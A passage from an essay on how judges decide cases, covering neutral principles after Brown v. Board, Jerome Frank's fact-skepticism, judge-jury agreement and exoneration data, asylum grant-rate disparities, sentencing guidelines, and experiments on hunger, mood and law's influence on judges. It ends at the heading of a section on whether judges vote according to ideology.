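This school of thought had the most trouble with *Brown v. Board of Education*. An 1896 ruling, *Plessy v. Ferguson*, had allowed states to segregate people by race if the separate facilities were equal. In *Brown* the Supreme Court held that separate schools are inherently unequal, mainly because segregation harms children's education. Within a few years the Court also struck down segregation on beaches, buses and golf courses. It cited *Brown* and gave no further reasons, although an argument about education does not explain why a city cannot segregate its golf courses.

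Herbert Wechsler, a Columbia law professor, took up the problem in a lecture published as *Toward Neutral Principles of Constitutional Law* (1959). He said that a court may overturn a legislature's choice only for reasons that "in their generality and neutrality transcend any immediate result". Wechsler admired the desegregation rulings, but he could not find a principle that justified them. One candidate was that segregation denies equality to a group without political power, but he thought this required the Court to choose that group's view of what segregation means over the state legislature's. He thought the question was about freedom of association. The state has to either keep apart people who want to associate or force association on people who don't, and he knew of no neutral principle for choosing between them. He hoped there was one, but confessed that he had "not yet written the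 opinion".

The best reply came from Charles Black, whose argument Harvard quotes at length. Black read the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection to mean that states may not significantly disadvantage Black people by law because of their race. Segregation was a massive and intentional disadvantage of this kind, so it was unconstitutional. Black claimed only that separating people was discrimination in the southern states in the twentieth century, not that it always is. He said anyone who knew those states' history could see this, and that the Court should be free "to use what it knows".

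Black's principle is general enough to cover golf courses as well as schools. It requires the Court to judge what segregation was for and what it did to people, but courts regularly make such judgments, as when they decide whether someone acted in good faith. A member of this school of thought could have added that many southern states kept most Black citizens from voting, so their legislatures had a weak claim to have settled the matter for everyone.

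But the rule in *Plessy* was general and neutral too. It let states separate the races wherever facilities were equal, and on its face it treated both races alike. A judge cannot use Wechsler's test to choose between that rule and Black's. The judge has to decide what equality requires, which is the kind of judgment the school hoped to control.

### Good reasons on both sides

Kennedy generalizes the point, arguing that the legal materials a judge has to elaborate contain conflicting logics and that there is no higher standard for choosing between them. So when the stakes are high, on his view, her moral or political views will influence her even if she sincerely tries to exclude them.

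The dissent in *Riggs* shows how this can happen. Judge John Clinton Gray argued that the legislature had specified how a person may revoke a will, and that the criminal law had already fixed Elmer's punishment. Taking away his inheritance, he said, would add a second punishment that no statute authorized. The principle that courts should not add punishments without statutory authority also has plenty of support in existing law. It even has some support from institutional settlement, because it leaves punishment to the legislature. The judge faces a difficulty like the one with Llewellyn's paired canons, but now has to choose between principles.

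Henry Hart and Sacks relied on professional criticism to show which reasons were better. Critics can catch a judge who treats a motorcycle with a sidecar differently from one without. They help less in a case like *Riggs*, where both opinions are competent. Kennedy also notes that people can learn the skills of a profession without its ideals, and professional criticism has little effect on them.

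When the critics do agree, it may be because they are alike. Eskridge and Frickey think *The Legal Process* expressed the confidence that lawyers felt in a period of economic growth and consensus politics. That consensus broke down in the 1960s. Women, Black people, the poor and others had got little from the "duly established" procedures that everyone was supposed to respect. *The Legal Process* never mentions *Brown*, though Hart and Sacks both defended the ruling elsewhere and Sacks marched on Washington with Martin Luther King. The omission therefore looks more like a sign that their method had little to offer when people disagreed about who counted as an equal than a sign of indifference.

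### What steadies a court

Thurman Arnold, a realist and former federal appeals judge, attacked the school's faith in deliberation. Henry Hart complained in 1959 that the justices took too many cases, leaving too little time for "the maturing of collective thought". In "Professor Hart's Theology" (1960), Arnold replied that no such process exists, and that discussion only hardens the views of people who already hold firm ones. *Correspondence*, a letter in *Constitutional Commentary*, links the attack to a later remark by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who doubted that longer discussion would change the justices' votes.

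Rehnquist was talking about discussion, but writing may work differently. The federal appeals judge Patricia Wald wrote in 1995 that it was not so unusual for a judge to change the reasoning or even the result halfway through an opinion because "it just won't write".

In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the realist Llewellyn listed fourteen "steadying factors" that make appeals fairly predictable. One is the duty to publish an opinion. Others are that judges have legal training, decide in groups, hear arguments from both sides on issues narrowed in advance, have secure jobs, and believe that there is a single right answer. On this account, a judge who could write a good opinion for either side may still be predictable, because her training and surroundings favor one of them. But this is not quite the separation of law from preference that Henry Hart and Sacks wanted, because another factor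 is "a known bench", meaning that lawyers know the judges and how they tend to think.

### Does writing reasons change the ruling?

In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), Zhuang Liu tested whether writing reasons affects how judges decide. According to his dissertation, he recruited 145 serving judges at a training college in Zhejiang, China, and asked them to decide whether a defendant had acted in self-defense or committed manslaughter. For half of them, the file also implied that the defendant was a corrupt official, which had no bearing on the charge. Some judges decided immediately, while others had to write their reasons first.

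Among the judges who decided immediately, those who read about the corruption were significantly harsher. Among those who wrote reasons first, the corruption made significantly less difference. These judges were also less confident in their decisions, which Liu takes as a sign that they had begun to question their first reaction. A further test replaced the irrelevant detail with a previous conviction, which judges had to consider by law. Writing reasons did not reduce the conviction's effect, so writing seems to have weakened an improper influence without making judges ignore relevant facts.

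A third group of judges wrote nothing but had to wait one minute before deciding, and this reduced the bias about as much as writing reasons did. The benefit may therefore come from stopping to think rather than from having to justify the ruling. If Liu divided the judges evenly, each of the six combinations of file and procedure had only about 24 judges, too few to detect a modest difference between writing and waiting.

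It also matters whether judges write their reasons before or after they decide. Liu's judges wrote first, whereas Hutcheson waited for his hunch and then wrote an opinion to defend it. In an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn (2016), *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, American federal judges wrote their reasons after deciding. Irrelevant facts about the defendant strongly affected their rulings, but the judges never mentioned those facts in their reasons. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, likewise found that Chinese judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify a biased result.

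All these experiments concern influences that judges know to be improper. A judge who notices that she is punishing a man for unrelated corruption has a reason to stop. Peckham had no such reason in *Lochner*, because he thought freedom of contract was part of the Constitution, and writing a long opinion did not change his mind. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, point out that earlier studies had not tested whether giving reasons makes judges follow a legal rule that seems unfair in the case before them, which is closer to what Henry Hart and Sacks claimed.

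Even the benefit Liu found may not reach many American cases. In another of his experiments, delegating the writing reinforced the bias, and judges similarly delegate opinions to their law clerks. Liu also notes that American judges write formal reasons for only a small share of their decisions. Juries usually give no reasons.

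## Why is a trial harder to predict than an appeal?

Canons, precedents and the duty to give reasons mostly matter once a court knows the facts. Jerome Frank, a practicing lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that most of the uncertainty in law arises earlier, when a trial court decides what happened. He developed this view, known as fact-skepticism, in *Courts on Trial* (1949), which has a chapter titled "Facts Are Guesses".

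### Rules times facts

In *Say It with Music*, Frank (1948) summed up the usual account of judging as R × F = D, meaning that a court applies a rule (R) to the facts (F) to get a decision (D). On this account, anyone who knows the rule and the facts can check the decision. But the trial judge did not see the events herself. She hears about them from witnesses, who may have seen or remembered them wrongly or may be lying, and she may misjudge the witnesses. Her decision therefore depends on what she believes happened, so Frank corrected the formula to R × SF = D, where SF stands for "subjective facts". In a jury trial, SF is what the jury believes happened.

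In Frank's example, Mr. Angry sues Mr. Brash for assault. One witness swears he saw Brash hit Angry in the eye on a certain Thursday. Two others swear they were with Brash all that day and that he hit no one. Both sides accept the rule that a person who hits another without justification has to pay for the harm. If the judge believes the first witness, Angry wins, and if she believes the other two, Brash wins. An appeals court would leave either ruling alone, because it has only a transcript and cannot say she trusted the wrong person. If Angry's lawyer thinks the judge is 60% likely to believe the first witness, he can put Angry's chance of winning at about 60%, and reading more assault cases will not improve his forecast.

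Roscoe Pound, the dean of Harvard Law School, thought that precise rules decide property and commercial cases almost mechanically. Frank replied with the example of a promissory note, a written promise to pay. The person who signed it can nearly always allege fraud, mistake or a later alteration. One judge may then believe the holder of the note, while another would have believed the signer. Clear rules would lead both judges to state the same law in their opinions, but not to reach the same decision.

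A judge can also use the facts to get around a rule. As a young lawyer, Frank spent a week trying a case before an able judge who ruled against him on every doubtful point of evidence and then decided for his client. A year later the judge explained that he had made up his mind on the first day. He thought the client was a hard-working woman who shouldn't lose her property to a rich plaintiff. The plaintiff was right about the law, but the judge considered that law unjust, so he found the facts for the client. He had ruled for the plaintiff on the evidence so that the plaintiff would have nothing to appeal.

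This is only one anecdote, and Frank thought that judges seldom do this deliberately, though they may do it half-consciously. But it describes a kind of policymaking even harder to detect than a strained reading of a precedent, because anyone who read the findings would see a correct rule applied correctly to the stated facts.

### The Upper-Court Myth

In a preface to the 1949 printing of *Law and the Modern Mind*, Frank divided the realists into rule skeptics, such as Llewellyn, and fact skeptics like himself. Rule skeptics hoped to predict decisions by finding the "real rules" behind the ones courts announce. Frank objected that they looked for these rules almost entirely in appeals. The pattern Oliphant found in cases on promises not to compete, for example, helps a lawyer only if the trial court believes his client's account of who promised what. Frank argued that no rule, announced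 or real, can prevent a judge or jury from believing false testimony.

Frank used the term "Upper-Court Myth" for the beliefs that unclear rules are the main cause of legal uncertainty and that appeals correct most of the mistakes made at trial. By the time a case reaches an appeals court, the trial court has usually settled the facts, so a forecaster doesn't have to guess them. Frank accepted that able lawyers correctly predict most appeals, and also most trials in which the parties agree on the facts. He claimed only that nobody can predict the outcome of most lawsuits before they begin or come to trial. If Lochner had denied that his employee worked more than sixty hours a week, instead of challenging the statute, the outcome could have depended on which of them the trial court believed.

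Llewellyn and Pound answered that judges share training and a tradition, which make their decisions more uniform. Frank replied that legal training does not affect a judge's private reactions to deep voices, thick glasses or nervous tics, and that jurors have no legal training.

Frank also drew on Sigmund Freud and the child psychologist Jean Piaget to explain why people expect so much certainty from law. He suggested that adults look to law as a substitute for the father they depended on as children. He called this a partial explanation and listed fourteen others, but critics often treated it as his whole theory. Llewellyn thought the explanation was a distraction. Psychologists today give little credit to such Freudian explanations, and Frank had no good evidence for his. His argument about trials does not depend on it, because witnesses can mislead a court whether or not it is true.

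### Do judges and juries believe the same people?

If private reactions mattered as much as Frank thought, two fact-finders who heard the same witnesses would often disagree. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel tested this in *The American Jury* (1966) by asking 555 trial judges how they would have decided criminal cases that juries had heard. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with felony trials in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, D.C., and Maricopa County, Arizona. Judges in the later study recorded their own verdict before they learned the jury's. Both studies counted a hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

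| | Trials in the 1950s | Trials in 2000–01 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 3,576 | 318 |
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

In *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968), the Supreme Court held that states must offer jury trials for serious crimes, and it relied on Kalven and Zeisel's study. According to *Liberation Reconsidered*, the Court cited the study against the objection that juries are "little better than a roll of dice".

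The agreement between judges and juries is less impressive than it looks, because both convict most defendants. When Spencer (2006) excluded trials with hung juries in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, agreement rose to 80% in the older study and 77% in the newer one. He then calculated that judges and juries who convicted at the same rates but ignored the evidence would still agree 62% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.47 in the older study and 0.38 in the newer one.

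The table also allows a rough test of prediction. Juries convicted in about 67% of the trials in the 1950s and 68% of those in 2000–01, so a forecaster who always guessed "guilty" would have been right that often. A forecaster who always guessed the verdict the judge favored after watching the whole trial would have been right 78% and 75% of the time, an improvement of only eleven and seven points. The judges were giving their own verdicts, though, and might have done better if asked to predict the jury's.

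But the disagreements were also more orderly than Frank's theory suggests. Juries were far more likely to acquit someone the judge would have convicted than the reverse. According to *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010), Kalven and Zeisel thought that close evidence "liberates" juries to follow values outside the law. Eisenberg and colleagues found support for another of Kalven and Zeisel's explanations, that juries demand stronger proof than judges do. When judges rated the evidence at the midpoint of a seven-point scale, they would have convicted about 65% of the defendants, while juries convicted about half. A defense lawyer can use this pattern without knowing the jurors' personal prejudices.

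Judge and jury also agreed more often when the judge thought the prosecution's evidence was strong (97 of 113 trials) than when he thought it was middling (104 of 149). Agreement ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% in Maricopa County, though the courts may have been trying different mixes of cases.

These results suggest that Frank exaggerated the importance of quirks, at least where the evidence is strong. They are a weaker test of his claim about prediction, because the judge and the jury had both heard the testimony. A lawyer advising a client on whether to sue has not heard it, so he must also guess which witnesses will appear, what they will say and how well they will hold up under questioning.

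### Reading a witness's face

Frank thought that the legal system was wise to leave disputed facts to the trial judge. She can observe a witness's gestures, expressions and tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out. But people are not good at using these signs to detect lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. They were also better at judging lies they could hear than lies they could only see, which is a reason to doubt judgments based on a witness's face.

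If judges and jurors are no better at detecting lies than the people in these experiments, Frank was right to call their findings guesses but wrong to think that seeing the witness helps much. However, most of the experiments used short statements, with no cross-examination and no documents to check them against. At trial, a judge may catch a lie because it contradicts a document such as a receipt.

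Trials could be predictable even if people are poor at detecting lies, since the same witnesses might fool everyone. In a second analysis, published in 2008, Bond and DePaulo found that people barely differ in their ability to catch lies. Whether a listener believes a statement depends most on how credible the speaker seems, and some people seem credible whether or not they are lying. A lawyer who has met the witnesses may therefore predict a trial better than Frank thought possible, even if the court believes something false.

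### When the court believes the wrong story

Spencer used the rate at which judge and jury agreed to estimate how often they were right. If each is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the rate of agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. For the 77% agreement in the newer study, *p* is about 0.87, or roughly one wrong verdict in eight. The true accuracy was probably lower, because a judge and jury who hear the same convincing liar tend to make the same mistake. With further assumptions, Spencer estimated that about 10% of the convictions were wrong. He warned against applying these figures to other cases, because the trials were not a representative sample.

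Exonerations give more direct evidence. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 3,646 in the United States from 1989 through 2024. Of the 147 recorded for 2024, 106 involved perjury or a false accusation, 38 involved a witness who identified the wrong person, and some involved both. By April 2026, the registry had found 97 exonerations for 2025, and it expects to find more. Harold Levy quotes the registry's latest report in *April 14* (2026) and notes that 39 of the 97 involved false or misleading forensic evidence.

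Sherman Townsend's case resembles Frank's example, except that there was only one false witness. *April 29; National Registry* (Levy, 2026) recounts that someone broke into a Minneapolis house and the people inside could not identify the intruder. No physical evidence pointed to Townsend, but a man in the neighborhood said he was certain he had seen Townsend running away. Although the rule against burglary was clear, a court wrongly convicted Townsend in 1998. The two men later met in prison, where the witness admitted that he had committed the crime himself and had named Townsend to confuse the police. Minnesota pardoned Townsend in 2025.

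Nobody can calculate an error rate from exonerations, because nobody knows how many wrongful convictions remain undiscovered. The registry also leaves out wrongful acquittals, and murder makes up 39% of its cases, partly because people work harder to overturn a murder conviction than one for a minor crime.

Exonerations are also better evidence that courts get facts wrong than that trials are unpredictable. In 55 of the 97 cases from 2025, officials had failed to disclose evidence that would have helped the defense. A jury that hears only one side's evidence may convict predictably. Two juries convicted Subramanyam Vedam of murder, in 1983 and 1988. He was in prison for more than forty years before his lawyers found evidence that undermined a key witness and mistakes in the analysis of the victim's bullet wounds. The juries' agreement did not protect him from bad evidence. The case also supports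 Frank's complaint that people expect too much of appeals.

### Facts that nobody disputes

A defender of legal certainty can reply that most facts are never disputed before a judge or jury. People pay their debts, companies deliver their goods, and most prosecutions end in guilty pleas. The cases that reach trial are unusually likely to have mixed evidence. This seems right, and it limits Frank's claim considerably. Someone who wants to know whether a will needs two witnesses can rely on the rule, and will probably never have to prove anything in court.

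The uncertainty of trials also affects people who avoid them. A defendant deciding whether to accept a plea bargain has to consider what a jury might believe, and so does a company deciding whether to settle a lawsuit. A fact that nobody disputes can also be false. In Harris County, Texas, well over a hundred people pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before laboratory tests showed that the substances were not illegal drugs. The outcomes of those cases were easy to predict once the defendants had agreed to plead guilty, even though the courts had the facts wrong.

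Forecasts of Supreme Court decisions avoid most of this difficulty because a lower court has already settled the facts. Angry's lawyer has to advise his client before the facts are settled. Even if he knows every rule of assault law and the leanings of every appellate judge in the state, he can only work out what would follow if the trial judge believed his witness, not whether she will.

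## How much depends on which judge hears the case?

Angry's lawyer would like to know whether a different judge would have believed his witness. He can't find out from his own case, because only one judge hears it. But researchers can measure how much the judge matters by comparing judges' records in the many courts that assign cases at random. Without random assignment, the records may differ simply because one judge gets weaker cases.

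### What a lottery can measure

Suppose a clerk randomly assigns 2,000 cases to two judges, 1,000 to each. Each judge gets about the same share of strong claims, honest witnesses and good lawyers, even if nobody recorded which cases had them. If one judge then rules for 20% of claimants and the other for 60%, differences between their cases cannot explain the gap, and chance would almost never produce one so large across that many cases.

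Such gaps are much harder to interpret without random assignment. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that American immigration judges granted asylum to 45.6% of applicants who had a lawyer or other representative and 16.3% of those who had none. But the lawyers were not assigned at random, and they may turn down weak claims, so some of the gap may be due to the strength of the claims rather than the lawyers' work.

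Random case assignment doesn't always allow a fair comparison of judges. It usually operates within a single courthouse, so it doesn't make judges in different cities comparable. Some judges have special caseloads, which is why Ramji-Nogales and colleagues left out those at two locations who mostly heard applicants in detention. In Louisiana's juvenile courts, repeat offenders go back to the judge who handled their first case, so only first cases are randomly assigned. Lawyers and prosecutors may change their tactics once they know who the judge is. A court may also not follow its own assignment rules. Researchers can partly check this by testing whether traits fixed before assignment, such as the defendant's age or race, are spread evenly among the judges.

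### Asylum

A person who has fled to the United States can get asylum by showing a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as religion or political opinion. The main evidence is often the applicant's own account, so the judge has to decide whether to believe it, as in the trials Frank described. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department and lack the life tenure of federal judges. They decide without a jury or fellow judges whose views might moderate theirs.

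Ramji-Nogales and colleagues obtained records of about 140,000 decisions that 225 of these judges made between January 2000 and August 2004. In the four largest courts, they compared judges who had each decided at least 50 claims from people of the same nationality.

| Court and applicants | Lowest judge's grant rate | Court average | Highest judge's grant rate | Judges more than 50% above or below the average |
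|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 30% | 88% | 50% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% | 45% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 52% | 84% | 28% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 67% | 96% | 14% |

Chance cannot account for these differences. In Los Angeles, the judges with the lowest and highest grant rates heard 117 and 118 Chinese claims and granted 9% and 81% of them, respectively. If both had been inclined to grant 36% of claims, each judge's rate would have fallen between about 27% and 45% roughly 95% of the time. The actual rates are much too far outside that range to be due to chance, even for the two most extreme judges on the court.

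The differences between cities were also large, but they are weaker evidence of the judge's influence. Chinese applicants won 7% of the time in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues knew of no reason why Orlando should attract far more genuine refugees, but cases were not randomly assigned between the two cities.

More recent figures show that the gaps have persisted, though not everywhere. *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned*, from TRAC, a Syracuse University research center that collects government records, reports the share of claims each judge denied. In San Francisco it ranged from 9.4% to 97.1% among 21 judges. In Miami it ranged from 52.6% to 85.7% among 13 judges, a gap of 33 percentage points. In the earlier period, Miami judges' grant rates for all the nationalities in the study ranged from 3% to 75%, a gap of 72 points. The comparison is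 rough because the two sets of figures cover different mixes of countries, but it suggests that the judges in one court can become more alike in how often they grant asylum.

TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* covers fiscal years 2016 to 2021. Which judge heard a case affected the outcome most in courts such as Chicago and New York and least in courts such as Sacramento and Atlanta. At Fort Snelling in Minnesota, one judge approved 60% of asylum cases over five years while another approved 11%, according to the Star Tribune.

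### Sentencing with and without binding guidelines

Federal criminal courts provide a test of whether tighter rules make judges' sentences more alike. Before November 1987, federal judges could usually choose any sentence up to a high maximum. Congress had a commission write guidelines, which took effect that month. They set a range, such as 33 to 41 months, based on the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's criminal record. Judges had to stay within the range unless they could justify a departure. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, so judges must still calculate the range but can sentence outside it.

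Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, estimated how much two typical judges' average sentences would differ for comparable caseloads. The expected difference was about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87. It fell to about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93, under the binding guidelines. Crystal Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, found that the differences between judges doubled after the guidelines became advisory.

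This counts against the view that rules don't constrain judges. If judges had always imposed the sentence they wanted and found a legal reason afterwards, it should have made little difference whether the guidelines were binding. But Yang also found that prosecutors seemed to decide whether to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences based partly on who the judge was. Some of the difference between two judges' sentences may therefore come from how prosecutors respond to them.

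Cohen and Yang (2019), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, used data on more than 500,000 defendants to compare judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents. Both groups gave black defendants longer sentences on average than similar defendants who were not black, but the gap was 3.0 months larger among Republican appointees. Republican appointees also gave women sentences 2.0 months shorter, relative to similar men, than Democratic appointees did. Both differences between the groups grew when judges had more discretion.

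### Disparity, ideology and error

A gap between two judges' grant rates does not by itself show that either judge is wrong. But suppose the law gives one right answer in every asylum case, and the strictest and most generous Miami judges each hear 100 Colombian claims. The strictest grants 5 and the most generous grants 88. If 30 applicants in each group deserve asylum, the strict judge wrongly refuses at least 25 people and the generous judge wrongly accepts at least 58, so together they get at least 83 of the 200 cases wrong. That minimum is the same for any number of deserving applicants per group from 5 to 88, and higher outside that range. The grant rates don't show which judge makes more of the mistakes. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues similarly warn that an unusually generous judge may be the fair one on a court full of harsh colleagues.

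If the law leaves some cases to the judge's discretion, both judges may be acting lawfully. Before 1987, for example, one judge could lawfully have given a burglar three years where another would have given five. American asylum law allows some discretion, since it says the government "may" grant asylum to a person who qualifies, but it is hard to believe Congress meant grant rates to range from 5% to 88%. The judges may also agree about the law but differ in how readily they believe an applicant, which would be Frank's kind of uncertainty rather than Llewellyn's.

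Similar grant rates don't show that judges agree. Two judges who each grant 40 of the same 100 claims could choose entirely different people and so disagree about 80 of them. A court can also be consistently wrong. Atlanta's judges differ little from one another, but that doesn't help an applicant whom all of them would wrongly refuse.

It is unclear whether ideology causes the gap. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found no statistically significant pattern by the party of the president whose attorney general had appointed the judge. Grant rates varied more with judges' past work. Judges who had never worked for the immigration enforcement agencies granted 48.2% of claims, while those with eleven or more years there granted 31.3%. Long service in enforcement may make people skeptical of applicants, or skeptical people may choose that career. Randomly assigning cases can't separate these explanations,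 because the judges' careers weren't randomly assigned.

The same study found that women judges granted 53.8% of claims and men 37.3%. More of the men had worked in enforcement, which might explain part of the gap, but it remained among judges with similar careers. Among asylum officers, who decide many claims before they reach a judge, men granted 44% and women 41%. A general difference in sympathy between men and women therefore seems unlikely to explain the gap among judges.

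### Parole before and after lunch

These gaps are all between different people, but the same judge might also rule differently from one hour to the next. Critics of realism have long caricatured it as the view that justice depends on what the judge ate for breakfast. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso tested something close to this in Israel in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011).

The study covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. The judges led two parole boards that handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. About four-fifths of the rulings were on requests for parole, and the rest were on requests to change the conditions of parole or imprisonment. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

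Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session. The share fell steadily to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. All eight judges were more lenient at the start of a session than at the end. The pattern remained after Danziger and colleagues adjusted for the seriousness of the crime, time served, previous imprisonment and whether a rehabilitation program was in place for the prisoner.

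They suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Refusals did seem easier, since they took 5.2 minutes on average, against 7.4 for favorable rulings, and the written decisions were about half as long. But the data could not separate the effect of food from that of rest, because the judges got both at once.

The argument depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues said that the order depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's attorney arrived, and that the judge knew nothing about a case before it came up. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disagreed after interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge. They reported that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each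 session. Those prisoners win less often, so the grant rate would fall even if the judge never tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for having a lawyer. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was as steep with that control.

Glöckner also showed that a tireless judge could produce much of the pattern. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favorable ruling. As in the Israeli data, the favorable cases took longer on average. The simulated judge works in one-hour sessions, and if a case would run over, she hears it after the break. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favorable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavorable ones. Out of every 100 cases, about 4 favorable and 29 unfavorable ones would fit, so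 only about 13% of the cases she can still hear are favorable. The long favorable cases move to the start of the next session and raise the grant rate there.

This simulated judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues said the real judges had none. Without that estimate, the simulated grant rate fell by only about 15 percentage points, and the decline came from the original study's practice of dropping the last 5% of cases in each session. Glöckner also could not reproduce the whole pattern. His simulated sessions began with a grant rate of about 45% rather than 65%, and he could not easily explain why real judges were also lenient first thing in the morning.

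Two of the original researchers later studied the same setting with new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analyzed 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The chance of parole again fell during a session, but by less, from about 60% to about 30%. It fell whether or not prisoners had lawyers, and the researchers found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length. The new analysis kept the last cases in each session, which may partly explain the smaller fall. It also left out administrative postponements, whereas the first study had counted delays as refusals.

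The famous fall to almost zero therefore looks exaggerated. A smaller decline may well be real, but the evidence for it comes from overlapping teams using data that other researchers cannot obtain. The two papers also describe the order of cases differently. According to the 2011 paper, it depended on when the attorneys arrived, but Meier and colleagues cite officials who said that the prison service set it at random, and only about 40% of prisoners in their data had lawyers. Meier and colleagues also mention a study in which asylum judges were less likely to grant claims heard earlier in the day, so the pattern is not general.

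If the order of cases really was arbitrary, the new data also give a rare indication that some decisions were wrong. Meier and colleagues estimate that when a prisoner's place in the queue raised his chance of parole by one percentage point, it lowered his chance of returning to prison by 0.6 points. The extra refusals late in a session would then have made the public less safe.

### Sentences after a lost football game

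Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, looked for a different kind of irrelevant influence. They asked whether juvenile court judges in Louisiana became harsher after defeats of Louisiana State University's football team, which has a huge following in the state. Judges might differ in the weeks after any big game, so Eren and Mocan focused on "upset losses", games that the team lost although bookmakers had favored it by at least four points. Once the bookmakers' forecast is taken into account, the result of a game should be close to random.

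The study covered the sentences that 209 judges gave 9,234 first-time juvenile offenders from 1996 to 2012. In the working week after Louisiana State's football team lost a game it had been expected to win, judges imposed sentences about 32 days longer, an increase of 6% on an average of 514 days. The effect was larger among judges who had been undergraduates at Louisiana State, and it fell mostly on black defendants. Unexpected wins had no significant effect, and neither did losses in games that bookmakers had expected to be close, games played by other prominent teams, or games that Louisiana State had yet to play. Upset losses did not affect whether judges chose custody or probation.

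The design is careful, but the team had only 14 upset losses, and judges sentenced 781 juveniles in the weeks after them. The standard error on the 32-day estimate is about 13 days, so the data are consistent with an increase of roughly 6 to 58 days. In the simplest version of the analysis, which doesn't adjust for the offense and the judge, the range includes zero.

The closest later test, Chen and Loecher's *Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning*, compares professional football results with 1.5 million decisions spanning three decades. Immigration judges granted 1.4 percentage points more asylum claims on the day after their city's team won than after it lost. After a win, federal trial judges imposed prison 0.6 points less often. These results make some effect of mood more believable, though they don't replicate the Louisiana study, because they compare all wins with all losses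 and come from other courts. They also suggest that the effect is small. A Colombian's chance of winning asylum in Miami was 83 points higher with the most generous judge than with the strictest, about sixty times the difference between a football win and a loss.

### The same file with different law

Court records cannot easily show how much the law itself affects judges' decisions, because cases under different laws usually differ in other ways. In an experiment, researchers can give judges the same dispute and change only the law.

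Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war-crimes case from an international tribunal. They independently varied which side a weak precedent favored and which of two defendants the judges read about. The defendants' personal characteristics were legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions, though the judges discussed it in their written reasons. The rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors who saw the design had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

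With about 16 judges on each side of a comparison, the margin of error could be as large as 35 percentage points. The effect of the defendant is large enough to detect despite this, but the study could easily have missed the effect of a precedent that swayed a fifth of the judges. Spamann and Klöhn also chose a weak precedent, which judges may be right to give little weight.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, therefore made the law clearer. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious claim over a car accident. The accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. Only one of these states capped damages, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. In the design that Klerman and Spamann (2024) describe, the trial took place in either Wyoming or South Dakota, which determined how the judge was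 supposed to choose between the two laws. Wyoming courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a looser standard and ask which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. They also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

This time sympathy had no detectable effect, but Klerman and Spamann also found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the rulings, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. In an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Spamann and Klerman (2023) add that judges were somewhat biased toward plaintiffs under both methods, and that those who should have used the looser standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead.

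The two experiments differed in how much sympathy affected the judges' rulings. This may be because an accusation of war crimes arouses stronger feelings than a car accident, or because the first result was partly luck. In both experiments, the law influenced the judges less than lawyers would expect. Even when a rule was fairly clear, the judges' rulings were hard to predict. Researchers have since given both experiments to AI models.

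That result seems to conflict with the history of the sentencing guidelines, which made judges' sentences more alike while the guidelines were binding. One likely reason for the difference is that federal judges used the guidelines every week, and appeals courts could overturn a sentence that ignored them. The judges in the experiment had less than an hour with another state's rule, and nobody could reverse their decisions.

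## Do judges vote according to their ideology?

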